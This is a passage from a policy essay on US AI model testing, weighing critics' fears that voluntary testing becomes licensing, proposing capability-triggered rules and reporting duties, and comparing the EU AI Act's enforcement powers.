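Other critics fear that testing will become licensing in practice. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, made this argument about the June 2026 order on voluntary testing in *What Should Be Done* (Ball, 2026). As evidence, he noted that the administration had forced Anthropic's Fable off the market and that OpenAI had then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Ball had joined OpenAI by then but was writing for himself.

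The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, also calls the voluntary framework a de facto licensing regime. Kristian Stout takes a milder view in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). He praises the order for keeping reviews voluntary but warns that a process with classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" and let officials pressure developers over lawful content.

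Licensing would be expensive for developers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argues that a frontier model earns its best margins in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day wait would use about a sixth of it. A developer could reduce the loss by giving testers access while it prepares the release.

Ball is right that the lack of criteria was a serious problem. But the government used its export powers to take Fable off the market, and it could have done so without any testing programme. Public tests would have made an arbitrary decision harder to defend. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes government vetting of models, also complains that nobody knows what would make these models safe enough to release. Publishing a threshold would at least address that complaint. Stout's warning applies more to the NSA's classified benchmark,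 which companies and the public cannot check, than to public tests.

Testing would still make later licensing easier. Just Security welcomed the June order because it would create the kind of benchmark that a compulsory system needs, but criticised the administration for making nothing binding. Casper and colleagues answer the general worry about overreach by arguing that any stricter rules would come from people acting on the evidence. That is a little too optimistic, since an official can use a test result as a pretext. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision, and a law forbidding testers to consider a model's political slant would each make this harder.

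Stout also fears that reviews will create a bottleneck that only the richest companies can get through. He doubts that individual releases raise the danger enough to justify reviewing each one, because models seem to improve gradually at finding software flaws. UK AISI's results from December are evidence against this view, since GPT-6 Astra broke into its hardest network in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Steady improvement can produce a sudden jump on a hard task, because a model that fails at one step of an attack never reaches the end, but the jump is still what matters to the network's owner.

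Large companies might also shape the tests. A developer that advises on a benchmark can favour tasks its model does well, or a danger threshold just above its model's score. Casper and colleagues also worry about industry influence, although they want more regulation. They note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. The best protection is probably a government team with enough money and expertise to write its own tests, so this objection partly supports a larger budget for the Center.

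Small companies would also need protection from the paperwork. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, told Congress in 2025 that small companies struggle with confusing and costly requirements. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. Ball suggests identifying these developers by their research spending, because companies already track it for tax purposes. A small company could still make an open-weight model more dangerous by retraining it, but if the company published the result, the Center could test it without the company's help.

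The last objection is that private evaluators do the job better, which is often true. METR's review of Anthropic revealed more about how AI is speeding up AI research than anything the Center has published. According to SmarterX, Ball wants government-certified auditors to check each laboratory against its own published safety framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover and what happens at each threshold, so a company could pass its audit by following a weak one.

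Private auditors depend on the companies that hire them, unless someone else assigns and pays them, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. They could run most of the tests, but the government should choose what they measure and do the classified work itself. It also needs enough staff to reproduce some of their results.

### Rules that wait for a measurement

Congress could pass a rule now that takes effect only when a model reaches a measured level of ability. Lawmakers who expect slow progress could vote for it because they would expect it to stay inactive for years and cost little, and those who expect fast progress could vote for it because protection would already be in place. Agreeing in advance also saves time, because major legislation usually takes years and models improve from month to month.

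Export controls offer a partial precedent. IFP recommended in 2025 that BIS state in advance the conditions under which controls would apply, so that companies could design products that avoid the controls. It cited a 2016 exemption for sensitive data that companies protect with strong encryption. All the big American cloud providers now offer data storage that meets the exemption's standard. IFP also wanted the Center to help define the technical limits in export controls. A threshold for AI models could likewise exempt a developer whose safeguards had withstood the Center's test attacks.

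When a rule depends on test results, chance can affect which models it covers. Suppose a rule applies to any model that finishes a specified cyber range in at least half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% could reach that threshold by chance and be wrongly covered, while one with a true rate of 60% could fall short and be wrongly exempted.

| Attempts | Chance that the 40% model triggers the rule | Chance that the 60% model escapes it |
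|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 17% |
| 40 | 13% | 7% |
| 100 | 3% | 2% |

Ten attempts are far too few for a decision with legal consequences, and a hundred would cost little compared with a wrong decision.

The law should describe the ability, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help, and let the Center choose the current test after a short public consultation. A test named in the law itself would soon go out of date. *Radical Optionality* recommends definitions that a regulator can update faster than a statute. Choosing the test gives the Center some power over who has to comply, so a developer should be able to challenge the choice.

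A more serious weakness is that officials who oppose the rule could prevent a finding, for example by delaying a test or leaving a result unsigned. Congress could reduce this risk by making the rule apply automatically if the Center reports no result within, say, 30 days. Developers would then want the Center to finish on time. An exemption for any model that an accredited auditor finds to be below the threshold would keep the rule from applying to such models merely because the Center had too few staff to test them.

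### Reporting duties that produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for laws that would produce evidence about AI. They include registering frontier models, reporting risk assessments and incidents, having independent experts assess models, and protecting employees who report violations. None of these requires lawmakers to decide in advance which risks are real. The abandoned 2024 reporting rule would have met a few of these goals.

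*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examines California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which already require large frontier developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries could cover the period outsiders know least about, when a company is using a model it has not released.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also identifies a circular problem with such laws. Whether a law covers a model may depend on how much computing went into it or what it can do, but a regulator often cannot demand this information until it has shown that the law covers the model. If a company kept a powerful model entirely in-house, the regulator might not know whom to ask. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, made for other reasons, would help. If a law covered every company that spent more than a fixed sum on AI research, the regulator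 could identify the companies from their accounts and ask each one about all its models, including unreleased ones.

A reporting duty can also discourage testing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If a law required developers to report their tests but not to run any, a cautious lawyer might recommend running fewer. The law should therefore specify a minimum set of tests, and perhaps give some legal protection to companies that report a problem promptly and fix it.

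### How the European Union does it

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before anyone had reliable ways to measure many of the risks it covers. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that EU law fully met nine of their 15 goals and partly met five, while the United States fully met one by having an institute to study AI risks.

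| | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered |
| Developer's tests | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | Voluntary |
| Government's access | The Commission can demand it | Developers can refuse |
| Penalty for refusing access | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
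| Power to stop a sale | The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model | No general power, though export controls can have this effect |

A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million for refusing the Commission. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so it is less strict than the vetting Third Way wants.

The EU's threshold shows what can go wrong when lawmakers set one before they can measure capabilities. With the chips that Commerce had approved for Tencent, and the assumptions used earlier, a company could carry out 10²⁵ operations in about two days, so the threshold covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. But the Act only presumes that models above the threshold pose a systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can add a model trained with less compute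 because of its capabilities. This design is better than a fixed threshold or none, because officials can correct the threshold as their measurements improve.

Thierer says that Europe's approach treats developers as guilty until proven innocent and has devastated its digital economy. Europe does build few leading models. Developers outside the United States and China produced only about 12% of notable models in 2024, according to figures in Bengio and colleagues' report. But the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so they cannot have caused Europe's low output in 2024. Earlier European rules on data and online services or a shortage of investment might have contributed.

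The Commission's new powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge them. OpenAI or Anthropic can refuse to let American officials at the Center test a model, but if the company sells that model in Europe, it risks a fine by refusing the Commission.
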